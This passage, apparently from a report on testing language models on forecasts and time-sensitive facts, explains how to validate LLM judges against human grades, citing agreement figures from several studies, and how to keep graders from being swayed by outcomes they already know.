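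An ordinary program can therefore do the grading that needs no judgment, such as checking whether a figure matches a particular release. The judge can assess the rest, given the relay date and the documents. The developer should compare the judge's grades with human grades before relying on them. Several of the studies did this, with mixed results.

| Study | What the judge decided | Human check | Agreement |
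|---|---|---|---|
| *BlindToChange* | Whether an answer dealt correctly with a death or change of office | 800 answers | 99% |
| Pham and colleagues | Whether a short answer was correct | 100 answers | 98% |
| Prior and colleagues | How good a legal answer was on four criteria | 192 answers | Correlation of 0.85 |
| El Lahib and colleagues | How much later information a page revealed | 134 pages | 76% exact matches |
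| Venkit and colleagues | Whether a source supported a statement | 100 pairs | Correlation of 0.62 |

The measures differ, but judges seem most reliable when they compare a short answer with a known one. Conditions and warnings need more human checking than dates and figures. In *BlindToChange*, the hardest answers to judge still mentioned the person who had died or left office but noted the change, which is the same form as an answer that gives an old forecast with a warning.

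The sample of answers that people check also needs planning. If 95% of answers deserve the mark for source, a judge that always awards it will agree with people 95% of the time but never catch an answer that doesn't deserve it. *BlindToChange* avoided this problem by having a person check equal numbers of answers that the judge had accepted and rejected, without knowing which were which. For a forecast test, two people should do this separately for each of the six marks, then discuss the answers on which they disagree.

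#### Forecasts that later fail

A grader who knows the result may mark a faithful report of a forecast wrong. Before the World Cup semifinal between France and Spain, an answer that gave Kalshi's 59% for France, with the source and the time, reported the market faithfully, even though Spain went on to win. The grader could just as easily accept "Spain will probably go through", which misreports the market.

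Graders should judge each answer only on the information available at its relay date. The answer key should leave out the outcome unless it was known by then, and graders should ideally work before the target date. If they can't, little-known forecasts are better than famous ones because fewer graders will remember what happened.

A developer can also test whether outcomes affect the marks. The developer gives two groups of graders the same answers about obscure events, tells one group that the events happened and the other that they didn't, and afterward tells both that the outcomes were invented. If one group gives higher marks for source, dates, probability or conditions, the graders are scoring the forecaster instead of the model. The same check works on a language model used as a judge and requires only a second run.
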